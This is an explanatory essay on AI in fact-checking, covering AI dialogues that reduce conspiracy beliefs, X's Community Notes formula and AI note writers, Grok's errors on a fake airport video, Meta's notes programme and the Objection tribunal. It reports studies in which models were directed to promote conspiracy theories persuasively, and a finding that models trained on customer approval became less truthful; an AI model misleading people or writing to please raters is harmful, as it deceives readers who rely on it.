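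In a *Media Psychology* study by researchers at Penn State and other universities, 291 Americans saw six headlines as simulated social media posts. Some posts carried a label from an AI fact-checker and others carried one from human fact-checkers. The label came with contradicting evidence, a note about suspicious wording, or no explanation. Participants preferred either explanation to none, according to Penn State's account of the study, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026).

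Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. They thought AI was better at spotting warning signs in the text, and people were better at piecing together evidence from several sources. They also assumed that machines were objective but lacked human judgement, and these two beliefs offset each other. This helps to explain why studies that only compare overall trust in AI and humans get inconsistent results. But trust is useful only if it is higher when the checker is right, and the study as McVerry describes it didn't test that and used only six headlines, which would be too few to do so.

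One way to limit over-reliance is to have readers decide before they see the machine's verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses DeVerna and colleagues' data among others, argues for combining independent judgements from people and AI instead of giving people the AI's advice. Combining judgements could help a platform that wants an accurate label, but it is less practical for a reader, who would have to judge every article before seeing its rating.

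### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The most encouraging results come from experiments in which a model argued with people about something they already believed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group then had a three-round conversation with the model, which was instructed to change their minds, while the others discussed an unrelated subject with it. The conversations averaged just over eight minutes.

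In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed the theory than in the comparison group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Both are falls of roughly 20%. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, the effect had not measurably shrunk. It would still have been 12.7 points if everyone who didn't reply had returned to their original belief. However, only 27% of those who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards believing it.

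A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. That is much better than the accuracy of recent models in tests of fact-checking, but the task was easier. The researchers had already decided which side the model should argue, and writers have been refuting many of these theories for decades. An automatic rating tool has to determine whether a claim is true, often with little evidence available. If it gets the answer wrong, its argument for the wrong side will be just as skillful.

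*Science* published an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added faulty rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, which lowered the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the average reduction at about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The individual figures above come from the original paper and may change slightly, but the main finding looks sound.

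*Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* found the same effect with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Conversations with the model substantially reduced belief among 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. They also made participants who had started out with unfavourable views of Jews more favourable towards them.

### Evidence, or the machine?

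People might have changed their minds because the model gave them good evidence, because they thought a machine must be neutral, or because it was patient and polite. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, who began with an average belief of about 82 out of 100:

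| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
| --- | --- |
| Original version | 10.9 points |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Model told to keep its answers short | 13.8 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 points |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

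Only the last version was clearly worse than the original. Without evidence, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, which had little effect. When participants explained what had persuaded them, they mostly mentioned facts and logic that answered their own arguments. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so the other features may still make smaller contributions. The last version also removed several things at once, including sources, specific facts and logical argument, so the result doesn't show which matters most.

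A second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message answering the participant's reasons, and by 1.4 after a chat about something else. After adjusting for differences in initial belief, the single message kept about 79% of the effect, though the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to about 100%. This is useful for tool designers, since few readers will spend eight minutes in conversation with a browser add-on.

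Trust in AI makes the conversation more effective but isn't essential. Across three experiments with 2,594 people in total, the conversation reduced belief by about 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was well below average. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that it also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. For theories about health, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are machines. But a reputation for political bias can make a model less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people given the stronger treatment found the model less persuasive by 0.31 standard deviations and were less willing to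 have it challenge their opinions again.

### Why an argument can work where a score fails

The effect of a bare score depends on how much the reader trusts the rater. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of a claim, or odds of 4 to 1, and a checker calls it false. If the reader thinks the checker is right 90% of the time, the odds should fall to 4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44 to 1, leaving the reader 31% sure. If the reader thinks the checker is right only 60% of the time, the odds should fall to 4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 2.67 to 1, leaving the reader 73% sure. A score of 12 out of 100 therefore has little effect on the people who most distrust the organisation that issued it.

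A specific argument depends less on that trust. For example, someone may think the Moon landings were fake because the American flag seems to wave where there is no wind. In *Just the Facts*, the model's answer was that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. The reader can look for the rod in the photographs, whatever they think of AI companies. The answer also rebuts the reason for the belief, which a low score does not do.

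*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct comparison, in two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Conversations about each person's own claim reduced their confidence in it more than simply telling them it was incorrect. Arguments tailored to a person's values worked about as well as those tailored to information. People with the strongest beliefs changed the most, although they also had the most room to change.

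None of these experiments compared a tailored argument with an equally detailed general one, so the evidence may matter more than the tailoring. If so, a rating tool could achieve much of the same effect by attaching a good explanation to each disputed claim, without asking readers why they believed it, as tailoring would require. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study and were paid to read the answer, while a reader with a browser add-on can skip it.

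### The same power in the service of falsehood

If detailed arguments persuade people who distrust their source, a liar can use them too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue both for and against conspiracy theories. They found that people are naturally no more resistant to a misleading AI than to an accurate one. Election campaigns could use the same method. *Just the Facts* cites a 2025 experiment in which AI canvassers in Canada and Poland became far less persuasive without factual claims. It also cites another in which telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence was the best way to change British people's political views. A canvasser can choose facts to suit either candidate, and readers will rarely check them all.

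The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against conspiracy theories produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the misleading conversations. Accurate conversations also improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while misleading ones made little difference. The 2026 experiments also tested safeguards. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

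These safeguards depend on whoever runs the model. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can leave out the instruction to be accurate and choose a model that doesn't refuse. The instruction also can't prevent unintended errors, such as the wrong verdicts in He and colleagues' experiments. And it may not stop a model from misleading people with true statements, as slanted news outlets often do.

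### What remains when the tool is gone

A reader who uses a checker every day might learn how to judge claims, or might stop trying. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested this with 961 Americans. One group received a verdict from an AI system with a summary of the evidence. A second explored the evidence with the system's help and reached its own verdict. A third saw unrelated news, and a fourth checked claims with whatever websites and tools its members normally used. Ten days later, the researchers tested everyone without the AI system. The table shows the average share of claims that each group judged correctly:

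| Group | Straight after the task | New claims, ten days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration with AI | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |

The AI system raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points while they used it, but left them no better at judging new claims. Having people work through the evidence themselves changed neither result. Much of what people had learned about the original claims also faded. Straight after the task, the group that received verdicts was 27 points ahead of the group that saw unrelated news on those claims, but ten days later it was only 8 points ahead.

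The success of the people who did their own searches is harder to interpret. Churina and colleagues recruited them later than the other groups instead of assigning everyone at random, and only 46% returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who returned may have been unusually keen. If the 54% who didn't return would have scored about 47% on average, the whole group would have done no better than the others. People who had practised looking things up may also have done so at home during the second test, although it provided no tool. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that searching for oneself builds skill, though it may well do so.

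The effect of the original corrections faded, which seems to conflict with the two-month effect on conspiracy theories, but the two tasks were very different. People in the conspiracy experiments spent several minutes on one belief that they had chosen and defended. Churina and colleagues' participants judged a series of claims they may not have cared about, and a verdict on an unfamiliar claim is easy to forget. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same claims over the same period.

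Over four weeks, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether pairs of headlines and images were real or fake, first alone, then after a discussion with GPT-4o, and then alone again on new items. The discussions raised accuracy by 21 points on average. But when people judged new items alone straight after using the AI, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session, and the whole decline came from fake items.

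The researchers suggest that people had come to depend on the AI, but tiredness or boredom could produce the same pattern, and the study had no comparison group that worked without AI. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the AI that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Of the 105 people who started, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks.

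Readers need some ability to judge a claim without the tool, because they have to notice when it is wrong. Losing some of that skill would matter less if the tool were always available and usually right, just as most people can manage without long division.

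## What happened on platforms: Community Notes, AI note writers and Grok

The participants in those experiments had agreed to read what a checker told them, whereas people on X, formerly Twitter, come across corrections while they scroll. In X's Community Notes programme, which began as a pilot in January 2021, volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and a formula picks the ones that everybody sees. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since copied the programme, and Forethought's sketches include "community notes for everything". Since 2025, software has written many of the notes, and users have also been asking X's chatbot, Grok, to check posts directly.

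### How the formula picks a note

A majority vote would favour whichever side had more raters. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's original name, instead looked for notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful, an approach called bridging. Their method predicts every rating from five numbers:

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here r̂ is the predicted rating, on a scale where "helpful" is 1, "somewhat helpful" is 0.5 and "not helpful" is 0. The overall mean, μ, is the same for every rating. The rater term, iᵤ, is higher for people who tend to like notes, and the note term, iₙ, is higher for notes that people tend to like regardless of viewpoint. The last two numbers are viewpoint factors for the rater and the note. If both have the same sign, their product is positive and accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint.

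The software adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, without labels for who is liberal or conservative. People who keep rating notes alike therefore end up with similar factors. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that negative factors go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones with right-leaning patterns. X shows a note once iₙ passes a threshold, which has been about 0.4 for most notes.

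Suppose μ is 0.4, every left-leaning rater has a factor of −1 and every right-leaning rater a factor of +1, and all are equally generous, so the rater terms are zero:

| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Note's viewpoint factor | Note term | Shown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | −0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Note B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

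Both notes have 90% approval, but the formula attributes most of note A's popularity to its viewpoint. It predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for a right-leaning one, which leaves only 0.1 for the note itself. Note B appears and note A does not, even though note B has 18 supporters and note A has 90.

The real calculation also includes a penalty that pulls every note term towards zero. Li and Bakker explain that the penalty stays the same however many people rate the note, so it matters most when there are few ratings. If the penalty had the weight of three extra ratings in the example, note B's term would fall to 0.5 × 20 ÷ 23 = 0.43, which is still high enough for the note to be shown. With the same average rating from only ten people, the term would be 0.5 × 10 ÷ 13 = 0.38, and the note would stay hidden.

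### Agreement and accuracy

Bridging measures agreement between people who usually disagree, not whether a note is true. Without the penalty, a note in the example appears only if the two sides' approval rates average at least 80%. If every left-leaning rater and half of the right-leaning ones find an accurate note helpful, the average is 75% and the note's term is 0.35, so it isn't shown to anyone else. A false note that 85% of each side find helpful has a term of 0.45 and is shown.

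The second kind of error seems to be uncommon, at least on one subject. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found that 97% of the notes it examined were entirely accurate. That figure doesn't measure how many accurate notes never appeared.

Only about one in ten notes on X appears, according to Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. He argues that bridging gives partisans a veto, so accurate notes on very popular falsehoods stay hidden even after thousands of votes. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, which has an interest in the question, but the arithmetic above supports him. Notes also stay hidden for other reasons, however. Many are poor or unnecessary, and Miller and colleagues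 found that 54% of the notes still awaiting a decision had fewer than ten ratings, about the minimum a note needs.

### What notes do to a post's spread

X first tested the effect on individual users. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw the notes were significantly less likely to reshare the posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, report a 25–34% reduction in likes and reposts in X's test. Because the test was randomised, the notes probably caused the difference. But the test couldn't measure a post's total spread, because when one person decides not to repost something, that person's followers may never see it, whichever test group they are in.

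An early study of total spread, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), compared engagement before and after X expanded the programme and found no significant effect on likes or retweets. The study suggested that notes may have arrived after the posts had already done most of their spreading.

Slaughter and colleagues could test that explanation because they followed individual posts. Between March and June 2023, they recorded the views, likes, replies and reposts of 40,078 posts on which somebody had proposed a note. X showed a note on 6,757 of them (16.9%). For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a visible note whose figures had followed the same path until the note appeared. If two such posts, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, later gain 1,000 and 500 reposts, the noted post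 would be expected to gain 800 without its note. If it gains 430, the estimated effect is a 46% reduction.

The table shows the average effects, measured 48 hours after the note appeared:

| | Change in growth after the note | Change in the post's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The figures in the second column are much smaller because of the delay before a note appears. Dividing 11.6 by 46.1 shows that only about a quarter of the expected reposts were still to come at that point. The fastest quarter of notes appeared within 12 hours of the post and reduced total reposts by 24.9%. The slowest quarter took more than 47 hours and reduced them by 0.1%. Views and replies on those posts grew faster after the note than they would have without one, possibly because a very late note reminds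 people of a post they had forgotten.

Posts with notes also spread through shorter chains of reposts than other posts that grew by the same amount, which suggests that notes influence strangers more than the author's own followers. Notes reduced further reposts by 55.1% for right-leaning posts and 41.8% for left-leaning ones. Slaughter and colleagues had reason to expect a weaker effect on right-leaning posts, because Republicans are less likely to rate notes as helpful.

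The effect on misinformation as a whole must be smaller than any of these figures, because most posts never get a visible note. If all 40,078 posts had been misleading and equally popular, the notes would have prevented about 2% of their reposts (11.6% of 16.9%). This is only an illustration, since many of the posts were probably not misleading, but it shows that coverage and speed matter at least as much as the effect of each note.

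### What a comparison without random assignment can show

Anyone with X's public data can count how many notes appear and measure how long they take, without a comparison group. The effect of a note is harder to establish because X doesn't choose at random which posts get one.

Slaughter and colleagues tested their method by pretending that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did. They found no effect during that hour, as expected if the controls are good. Their conclusions also held when they used only comparison posts whose proposed notes had scored well. This makes it unlikely that the two sets of posts were of different kinds.

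Another cause acting at the same time as the note is harder to rule out. If a newspaper exposes a hoax at noon, raters may agree on a note at one o'clock, just as users stop sharing the post because of the article. The method's estimate of the note's effect would then include the whole decline in sharing. X could settle this by withholding a random tenth of successful notes for a day, but that would deliberately leave some false posts uncorrected.

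Even a randomised test of this kind would measure behaviour rather than belief, and people may stop reposting a claim they still believe. The data also can't show whether posts without a note became more convincing, as unlabelled headlines did in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments. Being corrected may not teach authors much, since the 2026 paper that compared GPT-5.4 mini with PolitiFact's verdicts found no detectable reduction in misleading posts by users who had received a note.

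### Software that writes notes

The main weaknesses of Community Notes are delay and low coverage, so faster writers should help. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, with only people deciding which to show, and training the models on people's ratings. Several of the researchers worked for Community Notes. X accepted its first AI note writer in September 2025.

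Miller and colleagues, who belong to X's Community Notes team, describe the rules. A new AI writer has to produce 50 trial notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and opinion. After that, its daily allowance depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all its notes

The formula leaves out recent notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no decision. A writer with 30 helpful notes and 10 not helpful ones out of 200 has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. A writer with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500 a day. On the same measure, human writers average about 1.4% (10.4% helpful minus 9.0% not helpful).

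The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. It takes posts that users have flagged, or have asked Grok about, and predicts which ones could get a successful note. Two versions of Grok then research each post and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that look weak, unnecessary or badly sourced. After submitting a note, the system checks the note's ratings every minute and deletes it if they are poor.

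In June 2026, Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to appear as everyone else's. They received only 22% of the ratings, partly because Community Writer withdrew unsuccessful notes early. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, it was first 60% of the time.

AI writers' share of visible notes rose from an average of 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*. By May, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. DiResta (2026) found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six that dominate, although Indicator described the people behind the accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Raters still decide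 which notes are shown.

Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal, so each group covers posts that the other misses. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. However, if Community Writer's 52% share in June still held in September, everyone else was producing at most 89 notes for every 100 the year before (48% of 186). Human output would then have fallen by at least a tenth, either because AI writers discouraged people or because interest was fading anyway.

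X also introduced Collaborative Notes in February 2026. Grok drafts these notes and revises them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains.

### Are the AI notes better?

Community Writer chooses which posts to write notes on, so its high success rate doesn't resolve this. Its first filter discards 83% of the posts in the largest supply of candidates, including about a quarter of those on which people wrote successful notes. X rewards consensus, which favors systems that avoid claims that divide raters, including some of the claims that matter most in an election.

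Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X showed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes. But on posts that had both kinds, two-thirds of the human notes were written before the AI note, partly because X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. As a result, a typical human note collected 51 ratings and a typical AI note 22, so the penalty for having few ratings put the AI notes at a disadvantage.

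To get around this, Li and Bakker analysed the 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters near the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, and the gap was similar among left-leaning raters. Among right-leaning raters, it was only about 0.01. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as doing better across the political spectrum, which overstates the result for right-leaning raters, although the AI notes didn't do worse with any group. Raters' tags suggest that they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced.

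The researchers also recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but significant difference. The AI notes did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and had little or no advantage on AI-generated images and videos.

These results measure how helpful raters found the notes. Neither study checked the notes against independent verdicts, and a model trained on ratings learns to write what raters like. When Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on customers' approval, the assistants became less truthful. Raters who disagree with one another and can follow the links are harder to please than a customer who can't check the product, but they share some blind spots, and few will read every source.

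### Asking Grok

Users who don't want to wait for a note can tag Grok under a post and get an answer in the thread. They almost always ask just "is this true?", according to *Fact-check?*, so Grok has to infer whether the user doubts a fact, a picture or a quotation.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language requests to check posts, about 7,000 a day, from February to September 2025. The requests went to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival chatbot with an account on X, and made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two. By comparison, X published nearly 61,000 notes in roughly the first eight months after AI writers joined.

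People who asked Grok for a check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties asked about Republicans' posts more often than Democrats' posts, and both chatbots were more likely to rate the Republicans' posts inaccurate. Users choose which posts to ask about, so these results don't show how accurate either party's posts are overall.

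Grok and Perplexity often disagreed. On posts that both had rated, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the post true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time, only about six to ten percentage points more often than the chatbots matched them. Lim found the same rate of agreement between PolitiFact and the Washington Post.

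Versions of Grok that developers can use directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the version replying on X did. Their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly lower than the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The way X set up its chatbot, perhaps to answer quickly and briefly, may therefore have made it less accurate. Both chatbots now have newer models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

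In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. This is better than the result with ChatGPT 3.5 and closer to the later results with GPT-5.1. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a check when they knew it came from Grok, which did not happen when they knew it came from Perplexity.

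Grok may also have drawn people away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou projected the trend from the three months before Grok's launch on X and compared it with the three months after. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues noticed a similar drop in proposed notes but say their data can't establish the cause. Other changes on X in those months could also explain Zhou and Hou's result, and three months is a short period from which to project a trend.

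### A fake airport video

The best-documented failure dates from the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the war for its report *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had reached 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies.

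Before a community note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and a few more placed the damage at another airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It also reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, though the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

The note made a big difference. The earliest screenshot of it is from 2:39 pm, and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok went on to cite the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though some replies still treated the footage as real.

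Grok misjudged another fake video, of collapsing buildings, by relying on accurate reports from outlets such as CNN and CBS News. The reports covered real strikes on Israel, so they seemed to support the video. RealTiCheck, the system for claims less than a day old, also judges claims by news coverage and could make the same mistake. Grok handled another viral claim well, consistently saying in more than 170 replies that it couldn't verify a story that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent.

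DFRLab chose widely shared cases, so 31% isn't Grok's usual error rate, and the model it tested is now old. But in February 2026 Full Fact began putting the claims it was checking to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before it published, and it still found multiple errors. Some models said footage was from Iran or Israel when it came from elsewhere.

The airport case also shows that Grok and Community Notes are not independent. Grok cites notes as evidence, versions of Grok now write most of the notes that X shows, and questions to Grok help determine which posts the AI writers see. When Grok and a note agree, one may be repeating the other. The human raters are the only independent check, so the fall in their numbers after Grok's launch is more worrying than the fall in the number of human writers.

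### Meta's switch from fact-checkers to notes

Meta ended its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States in 2025 and introduced notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads that April. Later that year, Meta said it had so far published only 6% of the notes people had written, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*.

By September 2026, the programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and had published more than 50,000 notes. Meta said that over 200 million Americans had seen one in July. Mündges points out that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor, and compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried a fact-checking label in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference in human work, because Meta's software copies a fact-checker's label to every duplicate it finds, while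 each copy of a post needs its own note. The copied labels are still useful to readers who see the duplicates.

Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day as under the old programme. This is hard to reconcile with the European figure unless Meta is leaving out the duplicates. The notes also go to different posts from the fact-checks. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that Agence France-Presse's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts the bureau had checked on X.

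A note also has weaker consequences than a "false" rating had under the old programme, because it does not reduce the post's reach. It can work only by influencing the people who read it, and on Meta's platforms those readers have to click twice to reach the sources.

The US midterm elections in November 2026 were the first nationwide vote under the new system. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the vote and had a language model sort them. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had once told fact-checkers to leave alone. But many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a claim, so a count of notes overstates how many claims somebody has checked.

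In September 2026, Meta started testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It hopes notes will become its standard way of adding context, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). During the test, people can sign up as contributors, but the public doesn't see the notes, and professional fact-checking continues. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has urged Meta to keep fact-checkers alongside notes and warned that notes alone could cause real-world harm (The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026)).

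Mündges objects that Meta hasn't said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers. The test could produce unusually good evidence, because both systems will be running in the same countries at the same time. Meta could record which false posts each system catches and how quickly, then show notes, labels or both on randomly chosen posts. Meta has announced only that it will monitor the results country by country.

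## Rating companies in practice: disputes, lawsuits and public trust

A note on a Facebook post does little harm to the post's author, but a rating has bigger consequences when an advertiser or a chatbot acts on it, which gives the people it hurts a reason to fight back. Objection, which sold verdicts on journalists' work, took its site down after about six weeks. NewsGuard is now in court against the US government.

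### Objection's tribunal

The lawyer Aron D'Souza organised the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker. Gawker had published a sex tape of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, and the investor Peter Thiel, whom Gawker had outed as gay, secretly put up about $10 million for Hogan's case. D'Souza launched Objection on April 15, 2026, with Thiel's backing, according to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*. SAN reports that Objection charges at least $2,000 to challenge a published claim, while The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* found prices between $2,500 and $5,000 on different parts of Objection's site.

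Objection told the author about the complaint and invited a response. Its investigators, who it said included former CIA and FBI agents and award-winning journalists, then compiled a file of evidence. Several language models from major AI companies read the file and gave a verdict, according to Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust*. The verdict became public whether or not the author had taken part, but it was binding only if both sides had agreed to arbitration. The verdict also counted towards the journalist's score on a public "Honor Index".

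Objection ranked evidence by its "proximity to the underlying event", with court filings, emails and transaction records first and anonymous sources "lacking a traceable origin" last. In *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel*, Ward-Brennan quotes D'Souza as saying that an anonymous source counts "as low as a rumour" because nobody can replicate the information. That seems to include sources whose identity an editor knows, although Objection's wording could be read as exempting them.

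Treating an anonymous source as a rumour throws away useful evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a minister took a bribe, or odds of 1 to 4. A rumour that would circulate whether or not he took it leaves those odds unchanged. But a newspaper whose editors know the source and have looked for corroboration might be nine times as likely to print the story if it is true as if it is false. Its report should then raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, while a tribunal that treats the source as a rumour stays at 20%. D'Souza has a point that readers can't check the source themselves, and some newspapers' vetting deserves much less credit than this. But investigators could check a newspaper's record on earlier anonymous stories.

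The Honor Index had a related flaw, in that reporters could lose points without making an error. Ward-Brennan reports that it scored journalists on their use of anonymous sources, emotive language, clickbait and politicised language. Anonymous sources could lower a journalist's score twice, once by weakening the evidence for a claim and once directly.

### Who can afford to complain

D'Souza mainly argues that people harmed by coverage have no affordable way to respond. He points out that even Hogan couldn't pay for his own case. Objection promised a verdict in days, for a minimum fee of one five-thousandth of what Thiel spent. D'Souza is right that most people can't afford litigation. However, Objection's customers got no damages or retraction unless the journalist had agreed to arbitration, so they were mostly paying for a published opinion.

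A low fee also makes it cheap to harass a reporter. Suppose two reporters each make 1,000 factual claims a year and get 20 wrong. One covers a large company, which spends $20,000 to have ten of her errors investigated. The other covers schools, and nobody pays to challenge his claims. She ends the year with ten adverse verdicts and he has none, though they are equally accurate. Uscinski and Butler complained that fact-checkers choose suspicious claims, but here people with a grievance and enough money choose which claims to check.

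Critics were most worried about whistleblowers. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told SAN that some national security reporting would never appear without protection for anonymous sources. D'Souza did not deny that Objection might deter such sources. When SAN asked about an Iranian dissident who would be in danger if named, he said he admired people with the courage to speak publicly. That does not help a dissident who would be killed for speaking publicly, or readers who would never learn what the dissident knew.

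Chris Vlasto, a former head of investigations at ABC News, now defends clients. He says anonymous sources can destroy their reputations in seconds, but he still thinks journalists should be free to use good ones. Salon argues that Objection would fail because reporters could ignore it. It also argues that a permanent public score would make them hesitate before covering the rich. Both could be true, because a verdict with no legal force can still turn up when an editor searches for a job applicant's name.

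### What The Intercept found

One of Objection's cases, "The Public v. Hannah Broughton", concerned a report in the British newspaper The Mirror that Amazon employees had been made to work around a dead colleague. Broughton had taken the claim from an investigative outlet, The Western Edge, and credited it. Objection's system ranks evidence by its closeness to the event, yet The Intercept found that the evidence in this case left out the original report while including other articles that repeated the story, such as one from People magazine.

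When The Intercept asked why Objection was pursuing Broughton, D'Souza replied that repetition is no defence to defamation. He is broadly right about the law, but whether a reporter is liable for repeating a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. A score that mixes the two would count one original error against every journalist who repeated the story.

The investigator on the case was anonymous, for much the same reason that journalists protect their sources. D'Souza said that a rich and powerful person might try to bribe a named investigator, and that Objection would publish the name at the end.

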